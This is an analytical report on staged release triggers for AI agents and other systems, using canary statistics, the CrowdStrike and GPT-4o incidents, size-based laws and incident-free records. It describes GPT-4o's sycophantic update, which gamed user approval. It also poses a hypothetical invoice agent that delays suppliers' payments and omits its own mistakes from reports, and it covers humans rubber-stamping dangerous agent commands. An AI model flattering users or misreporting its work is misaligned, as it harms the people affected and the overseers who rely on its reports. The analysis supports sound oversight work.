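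### What a 1% rollout can reveal

Suppose people use a product 10 million times a day, and 1% of those uses go to a new version for one day. The canary then handles 100,000 uses. If a fault strikes one use in a million, independently each time, the chance that it occurs at all during the canary is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

| Fault strikes one use in | Expected cases in the canary | Chance of at least one | Cases a day after full release |
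|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10 |

A version without the fault always passes this test and a version with it passes 90.5% of the time, so the evidence ratio of a clean day is about 1.1. A 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once would require 3 million uses, which would take a month with the release at 1%. After full release, the fault would occur ten times a day, which hardly matters if a page fails to load but is serious if a bank account is emptied.

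Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes someone notices the single case. If one request in 1,000 fails for ordinary reasons, the canary already has about 100 failures a day, give or take ten, and one more will not stand out. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 doubles the count and is obvious. Error rates can therefore reveal common faults, but finding rare ones requires people or software to examine individual cases.

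Common faults can also go undetected if their effects take time to appear. If customers discover a wrong payment only when they read their monthly statement, a one-day canary will show no problem, however many people are in it. Some harms never produce a complaint, because the user doesn't connect them with the product or even likes what it did.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it released a routine configuration update that crashed customers' machines (CrowdStrike, 2024). The fault was frequent, fast and visible, so even a tiny canary release would have caught it.

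CrowdStrike did release new versions of its program in stages. The Stack reports that each version went through automated tests, use by the company's own staff and release to early adopters, and customers could then choose which of their machines would get it. Updates that tell the program which new attack methods to look for skipped these stages. They are meant to go out quickly because attackers move quickly, and CrowdStrike classes them as configuration data, not code. An automated checker was supposed to catch bad updates.

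CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the faulty update passed its checks. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests and the first several updates had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the two rules released on 19 July required that value, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The checker was also built to expect 21 values, so it had approved the rule.

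The earlier updates had worked without problems, but they would have done so with or without the flaw, so they gave no evidence about whether it was there (an evidence ratio of exactly 1). It took until 29 July to get about 99% of the Windows machines running the program back online. Withdrawing a bad file does little for a machine it has already crashed, so a small first stage matters more when rollback is weak.

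CrowdStrike has since started releasing these updates in stages. Each one goes to a canary and then to wider and wider groups of machines, with a waiting period after each step, and customers can decide where and when to install it. Google's example policy already covered this gap because its halt on releases explicitly includes changes to data. AI deployments can easily have the same gap. A firm might test every new model in stages and still let any manager edit the agent's standing instructions or connect it to a new tool in an afternoon.

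### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, went through several checks, and users liked it. It was also sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback and mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

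The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the review. OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are automated tests on fixed sets of questions. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

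The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

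The users' approval was especially weak evidence because OpenAI had also used it in training. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed had probably helped weaken the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The company then judged the updated model partly by the same kind of rating. This is an example of Goodhart's law. A model that has learned to please users will do well in a test of whether it pleases them, so the evidence ratio for sycophancy was probably below 1.

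OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored early use for the next two days, and by Sunday the problem with the model's behavior was clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. That was quick by most standards, but the update had reached everyone two days before the problem was clear. If OpenAI had done the same monitoring with the update limited to 5% of users, far fewer people would have been exposed to it.

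The testers' warning was imprecise. Several were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and OpenAI does not say how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. Still, delaying the launch for a week would have done little harm, and the testers were the only part of the review that pointed to the problem.

In response, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early phase in which volunteers give direct feedback. Letting expert judgement override good metrics is sensible, but it depends on the people with doubts being able to hold a launch that others want.

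### Autonomy that users extend themselves

Users can also move an agent to a later stage without a launch. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before each file change or command, but users could turn the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work from a user's instruction until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

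Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The rise in interruptions counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention, but over 90% of their turns still ran without interruption. Users most often stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, hanging or excessive (17%), and these reasons mostly concern getting the job done. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that new users approve each step partly because the default settings require it.

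None of this shows whether automatic approval is safe, because the study did not compare the harm done in sessions with and without it. The group that reached 750 sessions also leaves out people who quit earlier, some perhaps because the agent deleted their files. Software is easier to check than most work, as Anthropic points out, so automatic approval could be riskier in medicine or finance.

Other research gives reason to doubt that people who approve more of an agent's work trust it more. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Better code from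 the agents could explain part of the change, as Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

Developers who give agents more freedom do not seem to compensate with other precautions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who granted more autonomy tended to review actions less closely and were no more likely to use safeguards. Of all respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some actions this way. The sample does not represent the profession,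 and the results are self-reported, though developers probably did not overstate how often they skip close review.

Anthropic measured this kind of carelessness in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

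A firm could easily mistake a 97% approval rate for a 97% concordance rate and promote the agent. But if people approve 97% of ordinary commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, the evidence ratio of an approval is only 1.12, and it falls to about 1.02 after 50 requests. The agent is officially still at the stage where a person approves every action, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when approvals are a formality, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than the policy states. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. Like Weber and Taneja, it also recommends planting test cases among the real ones.

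Anthropic's remedy was auto mode, in which a second automated system checks each action and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic released it in stages, beginning with a preview in March 2026, and made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. It is fair to compare auto mode with what people actually catch, rather than what they would catch if they read everything. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic benefits when customers let its agent run for longer. On these figures, auto mode lets through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did, so more would get through in total if agents attempted more than eight times as many. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

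The spread of automatic approval is therefore a poor release trigger, because it reflects what users have become used to, but it is a good safeguard trigger. Once a set share of sessions run without approval, the developer could be required to add automatic checks, limits on what the agent can reach and a way to undo its actions. When Wu and colleagues asked what would justify more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

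## Revenue and user counts

As a safeguard, several laws already require a company to do more testing, disclose more or pay for an outside audit once its user count or revenue passes a threshold. None of these laws lets a system do more because it is popular. However, some companies attach rewards to commercial milestones, and there is a reasonable argument that strong sales are evidence of safety.

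### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines, applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), a judgment of the EU's General Court, lists the duties of a company running such a service. The company must identify and assess the service's systemic risks, and may have to redesign the service to reduce them. It must pay for an independent audit, give researchers access to some of its data and offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. It also pays the European Commission a fee for supervising it.

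After its European store passed the threshold, Amazon asked the court to annul the store's designation. It argued that the duties target systemic risks that marketplaces don't cause, which amounted to a complaint that the threshold measures size instead of danger. The court dismissed the case in November 2025. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025) explains, the judges accepted that platforms with more than 45 million users may expose a large number of people to illegal content, so sorting platforms by user count was neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate. The possibility that a fault could reach 45 million people is reason enough to require someone to look for it, so the court did not have to find that Amazon's store was more dangerous than a small one.

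On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission classed it as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts its search users in the EU at 159.1 million a month, three and a half times the threshold for designation.

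OpenAI published a user count of about 120 million in October 2025, but it has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT will have spent about 15 months well above the threshold before the extra duties apply. That is a long time when OpenAI can change the product's behaviour for everyone in two days, as it did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

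### State laws and the $500 million threshold

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has two thresholds (text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

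Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and comply with it. The act defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For each new model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of these risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also report regularly to the state on the risks of using its models internally. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

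Under the act, a state department must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definition of a large developer so that it applies to "well-resourced" frontier developers. Revenue is therefore a proxy for the ability to afford the work, while computing power is a proxy for danger. The legislature also found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that California may then need another law.

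Political opposition also affected the revenue threshold. The California State Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis, records that legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, both to address opponents' concerns. The higher threshold exempted a developer with $300 million in revenue from the heavier duties, although its models had not become safer. The threshold also applies to the previous year's revenue, so a developer that earns $400 million in 2027 and $4 billion in 2028 will not count as large until January 2029.

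New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by computing power. An amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). The act's duties resemble California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

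The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The act requires the statement to identify only the company, its offices, its main owners and three people to contact, though the regulator can ask for more. Unless it does, an unsafe developer can complete the form as easily as a safe one, so a completed form has an evidence ratio of about 1.

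Illinois brought back the audits that California had dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, a first in the United States. According to Wilson Sonsini, the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor can read unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, and reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements for its framework. A revenue threshold is sensible here because the companies above it can clearly afford an audit. However, a clean report would show only that the developer kept to its framework, which may be weak.

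### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to run adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it considers the number of users when deciding.

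Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria the Commission should consider when deciding whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. It also lists the number of registered end-users but sets no threshold for them. Neither number alone is enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment that also covers factors such as the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. An overall assessment is better than a single cut-off because an agent with 10,000 business users and access to their bank accounts deserves more attention than a translation tool with the same number of users.

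| Law | Size measure | What reaching it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Risk assessment, independent audit, data access for researchers, supervisory fee |
| California SB 53 | $500 million annual revenue, plus 10^26 operations | Published risk framework, summaries of risk assessments, reports on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
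| Illinois SB 315 | $500 million annual revenue, for frontier developers | Annual independent audit |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 business users; number of end-users | Weighs towards designation, which brings testing, risk reduction and incident reports |

### The $100 billion profit test

Microsoft and OpenAI once used profit to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a licence that covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built it. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a more concrete definition the year before. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most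 its earliest investors were entitled to receive.

Reaching this figure would have ended Microsoft's right to OpenAI's newer technology, but it would not have given any AI system more autonomy. The figure was also a poor test of AGI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and a company that had built AGI might spend all its income on computers and report a loss.

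The companies replaced the arrangement in October 2025. Under the new agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. If the panel confirmed the claim, OpenAI's revenue-share payments would end, and so would Microsoft's access to confidential research methods if the confirmation came before 2030. In April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of technical progress.

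The panel is an improvement because its members would at least have to examine the technology, and OpenAI no longer has the last word. But the panel would judge a system's capability, so a laboratory that wanted to give it more autonomy would still need separate evidence that the system was safe.

### Tesla's pay award

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award of up to about 424 million shares for its chief executive, Elon Musk. The shares are split into twelve equal blocks, each around 1% of the company. To earn a block, Musk has to meet one target for Tesla's market value, starting at $2 trillion, and one operating milestone. Eight of the twelve operating milestones are profit targets. The other four are delivering 20 million vehicles, reaching 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (FSD, Tesla's driving software), delivering a million humanoid robots and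 having a million robotaxis in commercial operation.

Tesla measures subscriptions and robotaxis as daily averages over three months, so a brief promotion would not be enough to reach a milestone. Musk earns a block of shares for each of two milestones, 10 million subscriptions and a million robotaxis, if Tesla also reaches the next target for market value. He receives the shares years later if he stays long enough. Neither milestone lets a car drive with less supervision, and Tesla decided separately to remove the safety monitors from its robotaxis.

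These triggers are carefully specified, with a measure, a threshold, a period, a measurer (the board) and a consequence. They measure sales and scale, and no operating milestone includes a crash rate. Unsafe cars would make the targets harder to reach, since a bad crash can frighten customers, investors and regulators. But the robotaxi milestone rewards Musk for an outcome that depends on passing many gates, and he has a great deal of influence over the ones inside Tesla. A commercial reward does less damage when the person who receives it does not control the gate. A drug company's chief executive, for example, may get a bonus when a drug is approved, but the FDA decides whether to approve it.

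### The argument for commercial release triggers

The best argument for using sales as a trigger for more autonomy is that customers stop paying for products that hurt them, so a product that keeps selling is probably not hurting many people. Heavy use also exposes faults that no laboratory test would find, and revenue pays for the engineers and reviewers who make the next stage safer. A founder might add that a benchmark is easier to fake than a sales figure, because accountants check sales and customers have spent real money.

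Customers leave unsafe products if they suffer the harm themselves, notice it quickly, know the cause and have an alternative. If an invoice agent often pays the same bill twice, the firm using it will soon replace it.

This mechanism fails when the agent harms someone other than its customers. Suppose it learns to invent queries about small suppliers' invoices because paying late improves its customers' cash balances. The customers benefit and recommend the agent to others, and the suppliers have no subscription to cancel. The suppliers can complain or sue, and liability law exists partly to push such costs back onto whoever caused them. But a lawsuit can take years, and a supplier owed £300 will probably not start one. Because this fault helps sales, the evidence ratio of strong sales is below 1 for it.

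Rare harms barely affect sales. Suppose 1,000 firms use the agent, each with 200 invoices a month, and one invoice in 100,000 causes a disastrous payment. Each firm then has about a 2.4% chance of a disaster in a year, so about 24 have one. If all 24 cancel, and 15% of customers leave every year anyway, the vendor keeps about 830 of its original customers instead of 850. It will meet any plausible revenue target with or without the fault, particularly if it is signing up hundreds of new customers. Publicity can make customers react to a disaster at another firm, but only if the victim speaks up and the press can trace the loss to the agent.

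Delayed harms do the most damage to products that grow fast. If an agent misreports sales tax and the tax authority takes three years to notice, a vendor that doubles its customers every year will have eight times as many customers by then, and its revenue will have looked excellent the whole time.

Some products also sell well because of a flaw. An agent that leaves its own mistakes out of the monthly summary reassures the finance director, who then renews the contract. The GPT-4o update similarly appealed to users who enjoyed its flattery.

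The claim that use produces evidence is stronger. Rare faults tend to stay hidden until a product has had many uses, and real customers do things that testers would never think of. But use produces evidence only if somebody examines what happened. An auditor's random sample of 1,000 payments measures an agent's error rate almost as precisely when the agent has made 20 million payments as when it has made 20,000. A million unexamined payments add no evidence except the complaints that happen to come in. A release trigger can therefore reasonably require a minimum number of reviewed cases, so that nobody promotes an agent after a short run of good results. Once an agent meets that minimum, its promotion should depend on what the reviewers found.

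Nor does it take revenue to produce this evidence. A free trial with the same number of users would produce as much.

Revenue can pay for safety work, and some of that work costs less per customer as a company grows. A filter that blocks fraudulent payments costs about the same to develop for a thousand customers as for a million. But the company may spend the extra money on advertising instead, and even a fixed share of revenue can buy less safety for each use as the company grows. Suppose a vendor spends 2% of its revenue on safety, charges £1 a task and handles a million tasks. It spends £20,000 on safety, or 2p a task. If it cuts the price to 25p and handles eight million tasks, its revenue and safety budget both double, but it now spends only 0.5p a task. It also has more income to lose if it pauses, so the commercial pressure to continue grows along with the budget meant to counter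 it. A gate could depend directly on whether the company has hired the reviewers and built the filter.

### Two equally risky agents

Suppose two vendors sell invoice agents that are equally likely to go wrong. Each makes a serious mistake in one payment in 100,000, at an average cost of £5,000. The only difference is popularity. Agent A makes a million payments a month and Agent B makes ten million. The expected harm is

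expected harm = probability of a mistake × severity × exposure

For Agent A, that is 0.00001 × £5,000 × 1,000,000 = £50,000 a month. For Agent B, it is £500,000.

A revenue trigger set between the two agents' revenues would promote B and hold A back, although B is no safer. If the next stage removed a human check that was catching nine mistakes in ten, expected harm would rise to £500,000 a month for A and £5 million for B. The trigger would therefore promote the agent whose promotion would do ten times as much harm if the decision were wrong.

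Popularity does affect how much it is worth spending to check a system for mistakes. If an audit cost £1 million a year and led to fixes that halved the rate of mistakes, at the present stage it would save A's customers £300,000 a year and B's customers £3 million. The savings justify the cost only for B, so B's vendor should have to pay for the audit, even though there is no reason to think that B is worse than A. This is the reasoning behind the size thresholds in the DSA and in Illinois.

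The formula also shows where size thresholds fail. User counts and revenue help to estimate exposure, but they are poor guides to probability or severity. An agent with one customer and access to a power grid could do enormous harm, so it may need more assurance than a recipe assistant with 50 million users. This is why SB 53 uses computing power as well as revenue, although a start-up with billions in investment and no revenue would still avoid the heavier duties.

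User counts also matter for misuse by a few people. If one user in five million would try to build a weapon that could kill thousands, a model with a million users has about an 18% chance of having at least one such user. A model with 45 million users, the DSA's threshold, almost certainly has at least one and would have about nine on average. Keeping a dangerous model's user base small therefore reduces the risk, but at the DSA's threshold the developer has to assume that such people are already using the model. The risk then depends mainly on how much the model would help them.

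### Size as a ceiling

A company's size is a good basis for deciding how much assurance it owes, and the company should provide that assurance before it grows. The DSA and the state laws impose duties months after counting users or revenue. A firm that controls its own rollout can instead set a size limit for the stage. For example, the invoice agent might be allowed to make up to 20,000 payments a month without approval. When it reaches 15,000, the vendor commissions an audit, and if the agent has not passed by the time it reaches 20,000, new customers have to wait.

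After a good audit, the vendor can raise the ceiling without giving the agent new permissions, because a larger scale is itself a new stage. Sales staff will dislike the rule most when demand is strongest, which is also when a hidden fault would spread fastest, so someone outside sales should keep the count and decide whether the agent has passed.

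## What an incident-free record proves

Incident-free operation is a better release trigger than revenue, because an unsafe system can sell well for years but will eventually cause an incident. However, the first incident may come only after the release. An agent that makes one disastrous payment in 100,000, on average, has a 61% chance of making its first 50,000 payments without one.

### The rule of three

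Suppose an agent makes n payments, each with the same chance p of a serious mistake, and one mistake does not make another more likely. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. The table applies it to an agent that will go on to make 20,000 payments a month.

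| Clean cases so far | Exact upper limit on the rate | 3/n | Serious mistakes a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 590 |
| 250 | 1.19% | 1.2% | 238 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 6 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.0003% | 0.06 |

A hundred clean payments are compatible with almost 600 serious mistakes a month at the next stage, though the true rate may be far lower than the limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that guidance tells drug companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make a very rare side effect look fairly common.

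The 95% means that a system with a true rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean run. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. To estimate the chance that the system is safe, a firm also needs the evidence ratio. Suppose a safe agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 payments and an unsafe one once in 1,000. About 97% of safe agents and 74% of unsafe ones would complete 300 payments without a serious mistake, so the ratio is only 1.3. Over 3,000 payments, the figures are 74% and 5%, and the ratio is about 15.

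The longer run is a good test, but it holds back a quarter of the safe agents. A firm would do better to require 4,750 payments with no more than one mistake. That would still stop 95% of the unsafe agents and pass 92% of the safe ones.

A clean record may also be unrealistic where harm has other causes. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 liver problems in a group of that kind, so they added a comparison group of similar size.

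### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would take about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only about a 22% chance of completing that distance without a death. If a fleet were exactly as safe as human drivers, measuring its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with a hundred cars.

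Testing the rate of more frequent incidents takes far less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a system matches that rate. Injuries are a reasonable surrogate for deaths if the same faults cause both. In the CAST trial, however, the drugs that killed patients caused no visible increase in less serious problems.

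### Conservative Bayesian inference

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers knew before the test began. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody knows enough to assign all those probabilities, and if the test produces no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result.

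With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor has to specify much less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. The assessor states an engineering goal, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and how confident they are that the cars already meet it. That confidence might come from simulations or from checks on a simple emergency-braking system. The assessor also states the lowest death rate that is physically possible, which is above zero because even a perfect driver can have a burst tyre. This lower limit matters only if an accident occurs.

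Many prior distributions fit those few statements. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test, so the assessor can't get a favourable answer from an unjustified assumption. If the assessor is 90% sure that the cars meet the goal, this prior puts that 90% exactly at the goal, because cars that only just meet it are the least likely of the good ones to have a clean record. It puts the other 10% just above the human death rate, because cars that are only slightly too dangerous are the hardest to detect.

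Write θ for the confidence in the goal, ε for the goal and p for the death rate that the company wants to rule out. After n miles without a death, the odds that the cars are safe enough are

θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]^n

The first part is the odds before the test, and the second is the evidence ratio. For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1. With θ at 90%, they start at 9 to 1, so the evidence ratio only has to be 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. With θ at 10%, they start at 1 to 9, so the ratio has to be 171, which takes 476 million miles.

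The method therefore needs fewer miles than RAND's in one case and more in the other. It also gives a company in a hurry an obvious reason to manipulate θ, so whoever wants the deployment promoted should not choose it. Incident-free miles alone can't support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor did not state how likely the cars are to be safer than the goal.

### Confidence bootstrapping

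A firm deciding whether to move a system to its next stage needs to know whether that stage is likely to go well, and rarely whether the system will be safe forever. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) bases a theory of staged release on this idea. A short period of safe operation justifies a modest claim about the next period. If that period is also safe, the longer record justifies a claim about a longer period.

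The assessor states the probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it is 92%, and the firm wants 95% confidence that the next period will pass without a mishap, that period can be five times as long as the safe operation so far. Here too the calculation assumes the worst. The most troublesome fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden but common enough to strike soon, which in this case means a fault with about a 70% chance of staying hidden until now. The chance that the system still has it is

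0.08 × 0.7 / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.7) ≈ 5.7%

Over a period five times as long, it would occur with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The chance of a mishap is therefore about 4.8%, just below the limit.

Suppose the invoice firm is 92% sure that the lock on unapproved payments over £500 has no fault. After 1,000 payments without a breach, it could allow 5,000 more, then 30,000 and then 180,000. The firm has no record to support the first 1,000, so for that stage it relies entirely on its initial 92% confidence.

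Bishop and colleagues give the example of a small fleet of self-driving vehicles in a controlled place such as a mine. Five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, which makes 120 vehicle-months and justifies another 600. If the fleet stayed at five, those 600 vehicle-months would last ten years. If the firm adds ten vehicles every month, they last about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, they last about 15 months. The firm can thus control its risk by choosing how fast to add vehicles.

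The argument holds only if the vehicles and the way people use them stay the same, mishaps are independent, and future trips resemble past ones. A single mishap invalidates it, because the system then clearly has a fault. The argument also needs a substantial chance that the system has no faults at all, which is plausible for a simple safety lock but not for a language model reading invoices. Bishop and colleagues suggest that for more complex systems the argument could assume a very low failure rate instead of zero, but only for short early periods.

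*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on autonomous systems, objected that arguing from mishap-free testing alone exposes other road users to undue risk, even with a "probably perfect" system. It proposed expanding deployment based on the strength of the safety case instead. That seems right for a first stage, when there is hardly any record. Later the two approaches can work together, since the safety case has to explain where a figure like 92% came from.

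### Cases and months

Many firms would write this kind of trigger as "90 days without an incident". An agent that makes one payment a day would then qualify after 90 payments, when an incident rate as high as 3.3% of payments is still plausible. An agent that makes 1,000 a day would qualify after 90,000, when the highest plausible rate is about 0.003%. Better units than days are test miles, which California counts for its self-driving car permits, and patients, which Utah counts in its AI prescribing pilots.

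Calendar time still matters for harms that take a while to appear. If suppliers usually complain about a wrong payment within six weeks, yesterday's 1,000 payments can't be counted as clean yet. The trigger should count only payments at least six weeks old. Otherwise, an agent whose payment volume is growing fast will look safer than it is, because most of its payments are recent.

### Records made under supervision

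A clean record from the approval stage reflects the work of both the agent and the clerk, so it proves less about the agent when the clerk is good at catching mistakes. If they complete 10,000 payments without a serious mistake, the rule of three puts their combined rate of serious mistakes below 0.03%. But if the clerk catches 99 in 100 of the agent's mistakes, the agent's own rate could be as high as 3%.

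Test cars with a safety driver have the same problem. Counting how often the driver takes over doesn't solve it, as Zhao and colleagues explain. Nervous drivers take over when they don't need to, and inattentive ones miss dangers that happen to pass without harm. Drivers also tend to pay less attention as the car improves, so takeovers can fall faster than danger. A company with a target for takeovers has a reason to lower the count, even if that doesn't make the car safer.

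It is better to record what the system would have done on its own. For invoices this is easy, because the firm can save each draft before the clerk corrects it and have an auditor check a sample. It is harder when the intervention changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that if a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may not have been necessary. Investigators have to simulate what the car would otherwise have done, so their answer depends on the simulation.

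### New settings

A clean record in one city is some evidence about the next city, but it is hard to say how much. Zhao and colleagues take the car that needed 69 million miles and suppose that it moves to a second city after driving exactly that far without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further testing. At 99% certainty, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80%, about 170 million.

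That last figure is more than the 69 million the car needed in the first city. This is because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the car met its goal in the first city, but for the second has only the 80% belief that it is no worse. A little doubt about whether two settings are comparable can remove most of the value of a long record.

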